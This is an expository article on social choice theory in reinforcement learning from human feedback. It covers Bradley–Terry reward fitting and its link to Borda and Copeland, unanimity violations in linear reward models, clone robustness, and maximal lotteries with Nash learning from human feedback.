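Training starts with a language model that already follows instructions reasonably well. The model generates several responses to each prompt. Annotators choose between two of them or rank a larger set, which developers then split into pairs. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

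Developers then fit a reward model r, which gives every response a score. They usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that an annotator prefers response y to response z depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only differences matter, so we can set any one score to 0.

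The fit uses *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. This is the same as minimising the sum, over all recorded comparisons, of

−log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response)).

A comparison adds 0.69 to this loss if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

Finally, developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Researchers call the model at this stage a *policy*, because it assigns a probability to each possible response. The standard objective is to maximise

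(expected reward) − (1/β) × KL(π ∥ π₀),

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the initial one, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. The best policy multiplies each response's initial probability by e^(βr(y)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β makes small differences in score matter more.

### Why the fit agrees with Borda

Consider a single prompt with a finite set of responses. Suppose that every annotator compares every pair, and that the reward model can give each response any score at all. (Real reward models have less freedom. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, note that a model whose scores are weighted sums of features cannot implement Borda.)

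Let p(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and let d = r(y) − r(z). This pair contributes

−p(y, z) log σ(d) − (1 − p(y, z)) log σ(−d)

to the loss, and the derivative of this expression with respect to r(y) is σ(d) − p(y, z). At the minimum, the derivatives for each response y must add up to zero, so

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ p(y, z),

where both sums run over every response z other than y. The right side is y's total share of support across its contests, which is its Borda score divided by the number of annotators. The left side is the total that the reward model predicts. The fit therefore reproduces every response's Borda score, even when it gets individual contests wrong.

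We still have to show that responses with higher Borda scores get higher rewards. Adding 1/2 to both sides, as if y also tied with itself, turns the left side into f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, including y. The function f is the same for every response and increases with t, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

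The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum, but it doesn't always have one. For example, if everyone prefers x to all other responses, raising x's score always reduces the loss. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a small penalty on the squares of the scores, which guarantees a unique minimum. The penalty adds a multiple of t to f(t), and the sum still increases with t, so the conclusion holds.

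In the five-voter example, where three people rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

| Contest | Actual support | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Each prediction is wrong by about 18 percentage points, but each response's errors cancel out across its comparisons. For example, A's actual shares add up to 120%, and so do its predicted shares.

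The gap between A and B is small, but training can magnify it. If the initial model produces each response a third of the time, the trained policy produces B 51% of the time and A 38% when β is 1. When β is 10, the figures are 95% and 5%. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same profile, with colours as the alternatives, to argue that RLHF can give counterintuitive results.

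Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual totals to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. Zermelo, Bradley, Terry and Ford all assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the data. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the link with Borda in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF.

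### Mistakes or different values

Maximum likelihood seems to justify this rule. Suppose that each response has a true score, which annotators perceive with random error. Economists call this a *random utility model*, and the Bradley–Terry model is the case in which the errors follow a Gumbel distribution. Annotators then disagree only because of these errors, and, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, adding more annotators brings the estimates closer to the true scores.

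But this justification depends on the kind of error we assume. In Condorcet's model, every voter has the same probability p, above one half, of ordering any pair correctly. According to *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025), Peyton Young showed in 1995 that maximum likelihood estimation under this model gives the Kemeny rule. In the five-voter example, Kemeny's ranking A, B, C requires one fewer mistake than B, A, C, so it is more likely by a factor of p/(1 − p), and A is the best response.

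Maximum likelihood estimation on the same ballots selects A under Condorcet's model and B under the Bradley–Terry model. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (2012) criticises Condorcet's model for assuming that voters are equally likely to err on every pair, which ignores how strong their preferences are. In the Bradley–Terry model, people make fewer mistakes about responses that are further apart in quality. Everyone prefers B to C, while A beats C only 3–2, which suggests that B is much better than C and A only a little better. The model selects B because this evidence outweighs A's narrow win over B.

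If annotators want different things, there is no true score to estimate. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat this as a case of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects an annotator's answer but isn't part of the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, mood, and interpretation of the instructions.

The same paper proves that some hidden context is harmless. If the hidden influences on different responses are independent and have the same distribution, then, under a mild further condition, the fit ranks responses by their average utility. This result applies when annotators just make random errors of the same typical size about every response, but not when some people love a response that others hate.

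The paper tests such a case with a synthetic example in which each response is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility equals the number. From 0.8 upwards, utility is twice the number for half the population and zero for the other half, so the average still equals the number. Response 1 has an average utility of 1, but its Borda score is only 0.55 because half the population considers it no better than anything else. Response 0.5 has a Borda score of 0.6, so it ranks higher despite having half the average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted scores to simulated comparisons, and these scores closely followed Borda rather than average utility.

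This happens because a response's Borda score is the average percentile at which people would rank it among all the responses. However much someone needs a particular answer, they cannot rank it above the 100th percentile. The rule therefore favours responses that most people find acceptable over those that divide them. Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that this rewards blandness. But it also stops a small group with extreme preferences from deciding the result.

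Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example that harms a minority. A company trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to university. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose that 80% of users each lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20% each gain 50. Mentioning it is worth 9.2 units on average, but 80% of users prefer answers without it. Majority rule would make the same mistake, since neither rule takes into account how much the grant matters to those who need it.

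Borda can rank options differently from average utility even when majority rule does not. In the five-voter example, suppose A's three supporters value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, while the other two voters value B, C and A at 2, 1 and 0. Total utility is then 30 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C. The pairwise majorities give the same order, but the reward model puts B first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for effects of hidden context in real data. They used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, but it was no better than chance at identifying helpful responses. A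 model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts. The figure was 25.1% for a model trained on both sets of labels.

Any method that merges two objectives into one score must trade them off, so this result is not specific to Borda. But it shows that reward models can hide a conflict that was plain in the instructions to annotators. The paper proposes estimating a range of scores for each response and judging it by the low end of that range. The better of the method's two versions cut the figure to 13.4% and reduced helpfulness accuracy from 68.2% to 66.2%.

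### The choice of responses to compare

Elections usually have a fixed list of candidates, but in RLHF the candidates are whatever responses the developers happened to sample. If they draw both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution, the equivalence still holds, with each opponent weighted by how often it appears. (If they select pairs in some other way, the fit need not follow Borda.)

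These weights can decide the winner. In the five-voter example, B does 40 percentage points better than A against C, while A does 10 points better than B against each of A and B, counting a response as tied with itself. B therefore comes first only if C makes up more than 20% of the sampled responses. If the language model improves and generates C only 10% of the time, A comes first, although the annotators' preferences have not changed.

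Rewordings have the same effect. Suppose the sample contains A, B and C once each, so C is a third of it and B ranks first. If we add three rewordings of A, C's share falls to a sixth and A ranks first.

Developers can merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to handle. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) calls them *approximate clones* and defines them by a measure of distance between responses. Approximate clones are close in content, whereas clones in voting theory may differ greatly as long as they are next to each other on every ballot. The paper also assumes that people's preferences between responses change only gradually with distance.

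A method is robust to approximate clones if, when a sufficiently close copy of a response is added, the existing scores barely change and the copy gets almost the same score as the original. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit is not robust in this sense. They propose multiplying the loss for each pair of responses by the weights of both, with lower weights for responses in crowded regions. A response's weight is the probability that a random point in the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other response in the sample. Four versions of A then split roughly the weight that a single A would have had.

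The weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if preferences change gradually across the space. In an experiment with neural networks, approximate clones affected it much less than they affected the standard fit.

The method does not specify how to measure distance, however. A measure based on wording might place a blunt refusal far from a polite one, while a measure based on meaning might treat them as nearly identical. In the five-voter example, B wins under the weighted loss if C's region covers more than 20% of the space, and A wins if it covers less. The result therefore depends on the developer's choice of distance measure, although it no longer depends on the number of rewordings.

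### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Developers can also change the voting rule by changing the data. For example, when several annotators compare the same two responses, developers can record only the majority's preference. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects do this and treat the minority's answers as noise.

The earlier proof still applies, but every p(y, z) is now 0 or 1, or 1/2 for a tie. Without ties, a response's total is the number of majority contests it wins, so the fit ranks responses by the Copeland rule. In the five-voter example, this puts A first. (The fit needs the penalty on squared scores here, because otherwise the gaps between the scores would grow without limit.)

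Copeland's rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency and elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, but it counts a majority of 51% as much as unanimity. The idea that majority labels remove noise is also hard to defend statistically. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* cites a 2005 result by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that a rule must satisfy reinforcement to be a maximum-likelihood estimate from independent votes. Copeland violates reinforcement, so it is not the maximum-likelihood estimate under any model of independent errors.

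### One annotator per comparison

Social choice theorists had examined these statistical methods before they became common in training language models. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) studies maximum-likelihood fits for a broad class of random utility models that includes Bradley–Terry. The fits satisfy a form of Pareto efficiency and are monotonic, so extra wins do not harm an alternative. But they can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences, and they violate *separability*, which requires that if the fits to two datasets each rank x above y, the fit to the combined dataset does too.

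Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the counterexample on majorities depends on some pairs having more comparisons than others. But the fit can also contradict the majority when the data are even, as it does in the five-voter example, where every pair has five comparisons.

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it violates these axioms. They answer that developers usually pay only one person to label each comparison. If exactly one annotator labels every pair of responses to a prompt, each p(y, z) is again 0 or 1, so Borda and Copeland coincide. They conclude that standard RLHF then satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency.

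The theorem is correct, but the "majority" in it is a single person. Suppose we draw one of the five voters at random, separately for each pair. The label for A against B favours A with probability 0.6, the label for A against C does too, and the label for B against C always favours B. There are three possible results:

- A wins both of its contests and comes first, with probability 36%.
- B wins both of its contests and comes first, with probability 40%.
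- Each response wins once and all three tie, with probability 24%.

The fit always respects the recorded labels, but it puts the population's Condorcet winner first only 36% of the time. In the tied case it also violates unanimity as Xiao and colleagues define it, because A and B get the same score even though the only label comparing them favours A. The paper acknowledges this violation.

When one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, the labels cannot contain a cycle, so the fit for that prompt reproduces that annotator's ranking. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of an earlier project that worked this way, with annotators ranking between four and nine responses at a time. In the five-voter example, A would come first 60% of the time and B 40%, which amounts to a random dictatorship for each prompt.

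Both calculations treat each prompt separately, but a reward model is meant to generalise across prompts. Suppose a thousand prompts ask for much the same thing and offer the same three kinds of response, and a different annotator labels each comparison. About 600 labels will favour A over B, about 600 will favour A over C, and all 1,000 will favour B over C. A reward model that treats these prompts alike must give each kind of response one score, and the best-fitting scores are those from the five-voter example, with B first. The guarantee therefore applies only if the reward model can learn separate scores for each prompt, and a model that did this would generalise poorly to new prompts.

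It is also unclear how common single labels are. Xiao and colleagues infer the practice mainly from cost, since a second annotator would double it, but they also cite work that assumes majority labels. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports their theorem as conditional on a single evaluator. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of RLHF "largely incidental", and they recommend majority labels if developers start collecting several opinions on each comparison.

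A simpler explanation for RLHF's success is that annotators agree about many of the things developers train for, such as whether a response answers the question. If nearly everyone prefers x to y and y to z, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all give the same ranking. The choice of rule matters most for contested questions, which may be a small part of the training data and have little effect on average performance scores.

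## When a reward model overrules a unanimous preference

If a reward model can give each response any score, and every annotator compares every pair, the standard fit ranks responses as Borda does and never contradicts a unanimous preference. But to score responses that no annotator has seen, a model has to calculate scores from features that many responses share. This limits the rankings it can produce, and the one that fits best may put y above x even though every annotator prefers x.

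### Linear social choice

Ge, Micha and colleagues study a simple restriction of this kind, which they call *linear social choice*. Each response, together with its prompt, is a list of d numbers called a *feature vector*, x. The reward is a weighted sum of the features,

r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d,

and training chooses the weights θ. Each voter also ranks responses by a weighted sum of these features, but with their own weights, which the developers don't know.

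Many reward models take this form in their last step. A language model converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and a final layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers. This is exactly linear social choice if training changes only the final layer's weights.

Suppose a linear reward scores three responses on a single feature, length, with values of 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them from longest to shortest, and a negative weight ranks them from shortest to longest. No weight puts the medium response first or last, so the reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings, as Nasipuri and colleagues point out.

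More features allow more rankings. With d features, a linear reward can produce every ranking of d + 1 responses unless their features line up, as they did here. But there are usually many more responses than features. Ten responses have 3,628,800 strict rankings, and a linear reward with two features can produce at most 90 of them. Each of the 45 pairs of responses ties along one line through the origin in the plane of possible weights, and these lines divide the plane into at most 90 regions, one for each ranking.

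Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) can therefore require a ranking that no weights produce. Ge, Micha and colleagues apply the axiom only when some weights produce the majority ranking.

### How a short comparison loses

Ge, Micha and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry fit can violate both unanimity and PMC in this model, even when every voter compares every pair. Their theorem covers any method that minimises the total loss over comparisons, if the loss is convex, never increases as the preferred response's lead grows, and is lower for some lead than for a tie. The hinge and exponential losses, also common in machine learning, meet these conditions.

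For example, three annotators compare four responses, each described by two features. Two annotators weight the features (1, 2), and the third weights them (−1, 0).

| Response | Features | Value to the first two | Value to the third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 1.050 |
| Q | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.543 |
| Q′ | (0.99, 1.01) | 3.01 | −0.99 | 0.538 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

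All three annotators prefer Q′ to Q, but the Bradley–Terry fit, with weights of about (0.507, 0.036), ranks Q above Q′. The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency (PMC), because the majority ranking is P, Q′, Q, R, and the weights (1, 2) produce that ranking.

The other five comparisons largely determine the fit. The annotators split 2–1 on each of them, and the loss is lowest when the score rises about as much from R to Q as from Q to P. P differs from Q by (1, 0), and Q differs from R by (1, 1), so equal rises require the second feature to have almost no weight. Q′ has 0.01 less of the first feature than Q and 0.01 more of the second, so it gets a lower score than Q.

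The model would rank Q′ above Q only if the second weight were larger than the first. Even making the two weights equal, so that Q and Q′ tie, would raise the loss on the other five pairs by 0.041 and lower it on this pair by only 0.007. The reduction is small because the two responses are so close that no reasonable weights would score one much higher than the other. If the data contained this comparison eleven times, the fitted model would rank Q′ above Q.

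This example depends on the annotators disagreeing. If they all had the same ranking, scaling up weights that rank every pair correctly would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, and no other weights could do this. When annotators disagree, large scores increase the loss because they make some annotators' answers very improbable. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a budget for the size of the weights, over which long and frequent comparisons have the most influence. They show that an explicit limit on the size of the weights can make the fit contradict a voter even when there is only one.

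Nasipuri and colleagues note that the original proof of the theorem uses an incorrect value for the weights, but that correcting it establishes the result. The mistake appears to be in the weights (1, 1) that the proof gives to the majority. These voters are supposed to prefer a near-copy of one response to the response itself, but with these weights they prefer the original. A large enough second weight fixes this, which is why the first two annotators in the example have weights (1, 2).

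### Majority results are not enough

Ge, Micha and colleagues prove that fitting the reward model to majority labels restores PMC under very mild conditions on the loss. But neither this method nor any other linear rule that uses only majority results restores unanimity, because a 2–1 majority and a 3–0 majority give such a rule the same input.

An example needs only four prompts with two responses each, where responses have three features. On each of the first three prompts, one response has an extra unit of one feature, and the feature is different each time. On the fourth prompt, one response has an extra unit of all three. Three annotators weight the features (−3, 1, 1), (1, −3, 1) and (1, 1, −3). The response with the extra unit wins 2–1 on each of the first three prompts, but the response with all three extra units loses 3–0 on the fourth, because every annotator values the combination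 at −1.

No linear reward agrees with all four majorities, since three positive weights cannot have a negative sum. A rule must therefore overrule at least one of them. If it overrules the fourth, it contradicts all three annotators. If it overrules the first, consider annotators with weights (1, −3, 1), (1, 1, −3) and (1, 1, 1). They produce the same four majority results, so the rule must give the same answer, which contradicts all three of them on the first prompt. By symmetry, the same problem arises if it overrules the second or third.

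Copeland's rule uses only majority results and satisfies unanimity when any ranking is allowed. In linear social choice, it can violate unanimity because its ranking may be one that no weights can produce, and the nearest one that they can produce may reverse a pair on which every voter agrees.

### Leximax Copeland subject to PO

Ge, Micha and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms, *leximax Copeland subject to PO*. (PO stands for Pareto optimality, their name for unanimity.) It builds the ranking one place at a time:

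1. List every pair on which all voters agree, and allow only weights that rank all of these pairs correctly.
2. Give each response its Copeland score, the number of majority contests it wins.
3. For first place, try the responses in order of Copeland score, and take the first one that some allowed weights rank at the top.
4. Keep that choice fixed, fill second place in the same way, and continue to the end.

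Each test checks whether any weights satisfy a list of linear inequalities, which a computer can do quickly with linear programming. For m responses, the whole procedure needs at most about m² tests. In the example with P, Q, Q′ and R, the Copeland scores are 3 for P, 2 for Q′, 1 for Q and 0 for R. The weights (1, 2) produce this order, so the rule returns it.

The rule satisfies unanimity by construction. It satisfies pairwise majority consistency (PMC) because it returns the Copeland ranking whenever some weights produce that ranking. It also satisfies majority consistency and monotonicity for the top place. But it violates *ranking separability*, a weaker form of separability. This property requires that if the rule returns the same ranking for two groups of voters, it also returns that ranking for the combined group. A linear version of Kemeny's rule satisfies ranking separability but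 violates unanimity, and forcing it to respect unanimous pairs makes it lose ranking separability.

The guarantee assumes that every voter's ranking comes from some weights on the same features. Any voter's weights then agree with every unanimous preference, so step 1 always leaves something to choose from. In the example about length, suppose everyone prefers the medium response to both the short and the long one. No weights satisfy both preferences, so the rule returns nothing. This is a serious limitation because preferring a moderate amount of something is common.

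Developers must also know which option the majority prefers in each pair, and whether that preference is unanimous. They do not need every voter's full ranking. Ge, Micha and colleagues suggest estimating this from a sample of voters, or fitting weights to each voter's answers and inferring that voter's other preferences. Majorities are fairly easy to estimate when they are not close. Unanimity is harder, because a single voter outside the sample may disagree.

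### Principles as voters

Some developers ask people or language models to compare responses according to written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Anthropic's Constitutional AI works this way. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter with its own direction in the embedding. A reward model that violates unanimity can then prefer a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

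They argue that linear social choice is more realistic in this setting, and that unanimity matters more. A large group of annotators will rarely all agree about a pair of responses, but three principles could often agree. It is also harder to justify a reward model overruling all of its own principles than overruling a handful of annotators.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward model does not solve the problem if we fix its flexibility in advance. For polynomials of any given degree d, they construct d(d + 1) + 2 responses on which the fit violates both unanimity and PMC. One principle, with two thirds of the votes, favours whichever response has more of the first feature, and the other favours whichever has more of the second. They agree on only one pair, in which one response has slightly more of both features than the other. The disputed pairs force the best-fitting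 polynomial to be close to −x − y, which penalises both features, so it ranks the unanimous pair the wrong way round.

A similar proof shows that a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width can overrule a unanimous preference, given suitable limits on the size of its parameters. The same is conjectured for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture of current language models. However, the responses used in these proofs depend on the polynomial's degree or the network's width. For any given set of responses with complete comparisons, a polynomial of high enough degree can match the unrestricted fit, which respects unanimity.

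### Changing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy's second approach keeps the linear reward and changes the data. They first extend unanimity to responses outside the training set, because agreement on the training responses does not determine how a model ranks new ones. The weights (1, 2) and (1, 10) both rank the earlier responses in the order P, Q′, Q, R, but (1, 2) puts (3, 0) above (0, 1), while (1, 10) puts it below.

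Under the extended axiom, whenever all voters prefer one possible response to another, the reward must be higher for the preferred response. If the voters agree about at least one possible pair, the reward's weights must therefore be a linear combination of the voters' weights, with nonnegative coefficients that are not all zero. This resembles Harsanyi's theorem, in which a similar condition leads to a weighted sum of utilities. The Bradley–Terry fit in the example does not meet this condition, because it equals 0.018 times the majority's weights minus 0.489 times the third annotator's, which gives that annotator negative influence.

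Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the extended axiom holds if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space equally and all have the same length. The theorem applies to Bradley–Terry and many other losses, provided that at least two voters have different directions. By symmetry, each voter's loss depends only on the size of the reward's weights and their angle to the voter's weights. Suppose a change in features that every voter likes lowers the reward. We can turn the reward's weights towards that change, keeping their size the same, so that they make a smaller angle with every voter's weights. This reduces every voter's loss, so the original weights were not the best fit.

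Both conditions matter, since Bradley–Terry can still violate unanimity when directions are uniform but lengths vary. Developers can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference between two feature vectors by its length before computing the loss. In the example with P, Q, Q′ and R, this alone would put Q′ above Q. Uniform directions are harder to achieve, since developers may have to reweight the data or collect more comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy do not calculate how many comparisons they would need.

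Even ideal data do not restore pairwise majority consistency (PMC), but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a loss. Suppose voters fall into two groups, each with its own set of weights. With comparisons in every direction, PMC requires the reward to follow the larger group completely, so the reward switches from one set of weights to the other when the first group shrinks from 51% to 49%. A compromise between the two sets may be better.

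### Richer features and cycles

Another remedy is to improve the features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* divides a reward model's avoidable loss into an *embedding loss*, which comes from treating different responses as identical, and an *agreement cost*, which comes from forcing the remaining preferences into a single list of scores. Richer features reduce the embedding loss, but they can increase the agreement cost by revealing preference cycles that a cruder embedding hides.

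In the three-voter Condorcet cycle, a reward model whose embedding cannot distinguish A from C must give them equal scores, although two thirds of the voters prefer C. If the embedding distinguishes all three alternatives, matching each majority would require a score difference of log 2 in favour of the alternative it prefers. These differences add up to 3 log 2 around the cycle, but score differences around a cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three alternatives the same score in either case, so the total loss is the same and only the explanation for it changes.

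The paper reports that in experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. This probably reflects limits on the data or on how the model turned features into scores. If a richer embedding keeps every distinction that a cruder one makes, a model that can assign scores freely can reproduce any scores based on the cruder embedding, so its best possible loss cannot be higher. Better features can therefore prevent violations of unanimity, but they cannot remove a cycle.

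### Measuring the departure from linearity

Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction to each response's linear score, without assuming that voters' preferences are linear, and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. In the example about length, a weight of 1 and a correction of 1.001 for the medium response give scores of 0, 2.001 and 2, so the medium response ranks first.

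The method corrects the scores so that whenever everyone or a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response scores higher by at least a small required margin. If the majority preferences form cycles, it first breaks them by ordering the responses from fewest to most majority defeats and dropping each majority preference that contradicts this order. This never drops a unanimous preference, because if everyone prefers x to y, then x beats y and everything that y beats, so x has fewer defeats. If the required margin is small enough, the total correction measures how far the preferences are from being linear.

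The corrections apply only to the responses in the data, so they cannot help score new ones. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong, and the developers keep only that part. Dropping the corrections removes the guarantee, so this version has to be judged by how many violations remain.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested it on data that Google DeepMind collected for the Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 groups, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written about a topic. Each trial used 500 randomly chosen groups. An existing sentence encoder turned each question and statement into 768 features, and in further runs they compressed these into fewer features. The table gives the average share of preferences that each linear reward reversed.

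| Features | Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | Nasipuri and colleagues | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |
| 768 | Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| 500 | Nasipuri and colleagues | 5.07% | 16.12% | 13.31% |
| 500 | Linear Bradley–Terry | 3.34% | 26.35% | 20.50% |

The paper reports a 16.12% reduction in violations, which is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, from 17.51% to 1.39%. The method therefore removed about 92% of the violations. With 500 features, its advantage was much smaller, and Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the method did. The same was true with 150, 200 and 250 features. The method still does better overall because most pairs are not unanimous.

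The results may also exaggerate how well the method would work on new responses. The paper describes no test on responses that weren't used in the fitting, and with 768 weights and only 500 groups of four statements, a model can match many preferences without learning anything general. Nasipuri and colleagues also kept the Bradley–Terry weights between −1 and 1 and stopped the fitting after at most 100 steps. Either limit could have added violations, and Hollender and Kraiczy's single-voter example shows how the limit on the weights might do so.

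None of these papers measures how often large deployed reward models overrule unanimous preferences. Ge, Micha and colleagues describe their results as theoretical, and their proofs use responses chosen so that the failure occurs. The Habermas Machine figures are the closest measurement, but they come from linear rewards on a fixed sentence encoder. Developers often train the embedding along with the final weights. Developers who collect several opinions on each comparison could check their models by counting the unanimous preferences that the scores reverse, preferably on responses left out of training.

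## Lotteries over responses and the welfare lost by using comparisons

A reward model scores all responses on one scale, so it cannot represent a majority cycle. Another approach uses the pairwise majorities instead of scores to choose a probability for each response. This suits language models, which usually sample their responses at random.

### Maximal lotteries

The *majority margin* of y over z is the share of annotators who prefer y minus the share who prefer z, so a 3–2 majority has a margin of 0.2. To compare two lotteries, we draw one response from each, independently, and take the average margin. A lottery p is a *maximal lottery* if no other lottery beats it in this sense:

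Σ p(y) q(z) M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every lottery q,

where M(y, z) is the margin of y over z and the sum runs over all pairs of responses.

We can also describe maximal lotteries using a game. Two players each name a response, and the player whose response wins the majority vote takes points equal to the margin from the other. The game treats both players alike, so by John von Neumann's minimax theorem each has a random strategy that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. The maximal lotteries are exactly these equilibrium strategies. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and credit Peter Fishburn with developing it in 1984.

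In the three-voter Condorcet cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a margin of 1/3. The maximal lottery gives each a probability of one third. Each response beats one of the three, loses to another by the same margin and ties with itself, so its average margin against the lottery is zero. Any other lottery loses to at least one of A, B and C. When the margins in a cycle of three differ, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

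In the five-voter example, where A beats both B and C by 3–2, the only maximal lottery chooses A with certainty, because A beats any lottery that sometimes selects B or C. The same is true whenever there is a Condorcet winner. A maximal lottery therefore does not represent minorities in proportion to their numbers, whereas random dictatorship would choose B 40% of the time here.

### Which axioms maximal lotteries satisfy

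Maximal lotteries satisfy anonymity, neutrality and Condorcet consistency. They also never select a response y if everyone prefers some other response x to y. Anyone who prefers y to a third response also prefers x to that response, so x does at least as well as y against every other response, and x beats y. Moving y's probability to x would therefore give a lottery that beats the original.

Maximal lotteries also avoid two of the earlier conflicts between axioms. One is between Condorcet consistency and reinforcement, which are incompatible for rules that return winners. Maximal lotteries satisfy a version of reinforcement for lotteries: if two groups have a maximal lottery in common, it is also maximal for the merged group. This is because the lottery's average margin against any response is never negative in either group, so the sum of the two is never negative.

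The other conflict was with participation. Suppose voters prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better result when we draw once from each. If a new voter changes the maximal lottery from p to p′, the original voters did not favour p′ over p on balance, and the enlarged group does not favour p over p′. The new voter therefore cannot prefer p to p′, so no voter does worse by voting.

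Maximal lotteries violate monotonicity, since an alternative can lose probability when a voter ranks it higher. Suppose five people submit the rankings ABC, BCA, CAB, CAB and BAC. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by 3–2, so the maximal lottery gives each a probability of 1/3. If the last voter moves A above B, A's win over B grows to 4–1 and the other two results stay the same. The probabilities become 1/5 for A, 1/5 for B and 3/5 for C. Maximal lotteries are not strategyproof either, because Gibbard's theorem on lotteries shows that random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules under which a unanimous favourite must win.

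Adding exact clones of a response does not change the other responses' chances of being chosen. But Halpern and colleagues note that approximate clones can change these chances, however close they are to the original. For example, suppose x beats y by 51% to 49%, so x is chosen for certain. Developers then add a near-copy of x that beats x and loses to y, both by 51% to 49%. This creates a cycle with equal margins, and y's probability rises from 0 to one third.

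### Two characterisations and Arrow's conditions

Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig proved in 2016 that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies two consistency axioms, given some technical conditions such as continuity. One axiom is reinforcement, adapted to lotteries. The other, *composition consistency*, strengthens independence of clones by also requiring a rule to divide probability among clones in the same proportions as it would if they were the only alternatives. No rule without lotteries can satisfy the corresponding pair of axioms.

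In 2020, Brandl and Brandt connected maximal lotteries to Arrow's theorem. They kept unanimity and IIA, strengthened non-dictatorship to anonymity, and let the group compare lotteries as well as single alternatives. They replaced transitivity with the requirement that preferences be continuous and convex, which guarantees that the group has a most preferred lottery.

Under these conditions, voters may rank the alternatives in any way, but each voter's ranking must determine their preferences between lotteries. It can do so only through the comparison used above for participation, in which voters prefer the lottery more likely to give them the better result. The collective preference must then add up the voters' preferences with equal weights, and its most preferred lotteries are the maximal lotteries. It agrees with pairwise majority between single alternatives, so it can cycle. Arrow's theorem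 still holds because this approach gives up the collective ranking and keeps only the ability to choose.

The restriction on how voters compare lotteries is strong. It requires someone who ranks A over B and B over C to prefer a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of C to getting B for certain. This is unreasonable if B is almost as good as A and C is a disaster.

### Nash learning from human feedback

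*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper, applies the same idea to language models. Developers fit a *preference model*, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, it can predict a cycle. They then look for a policy π that does best against its strongest opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′),

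where P is the chance that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. For one prompt with a finite list of responses, the solution is a maximal lottery. The list of possible responses is too long to solve the game directly, so in practice the model trains by *self-play*, competing against versions of itself.

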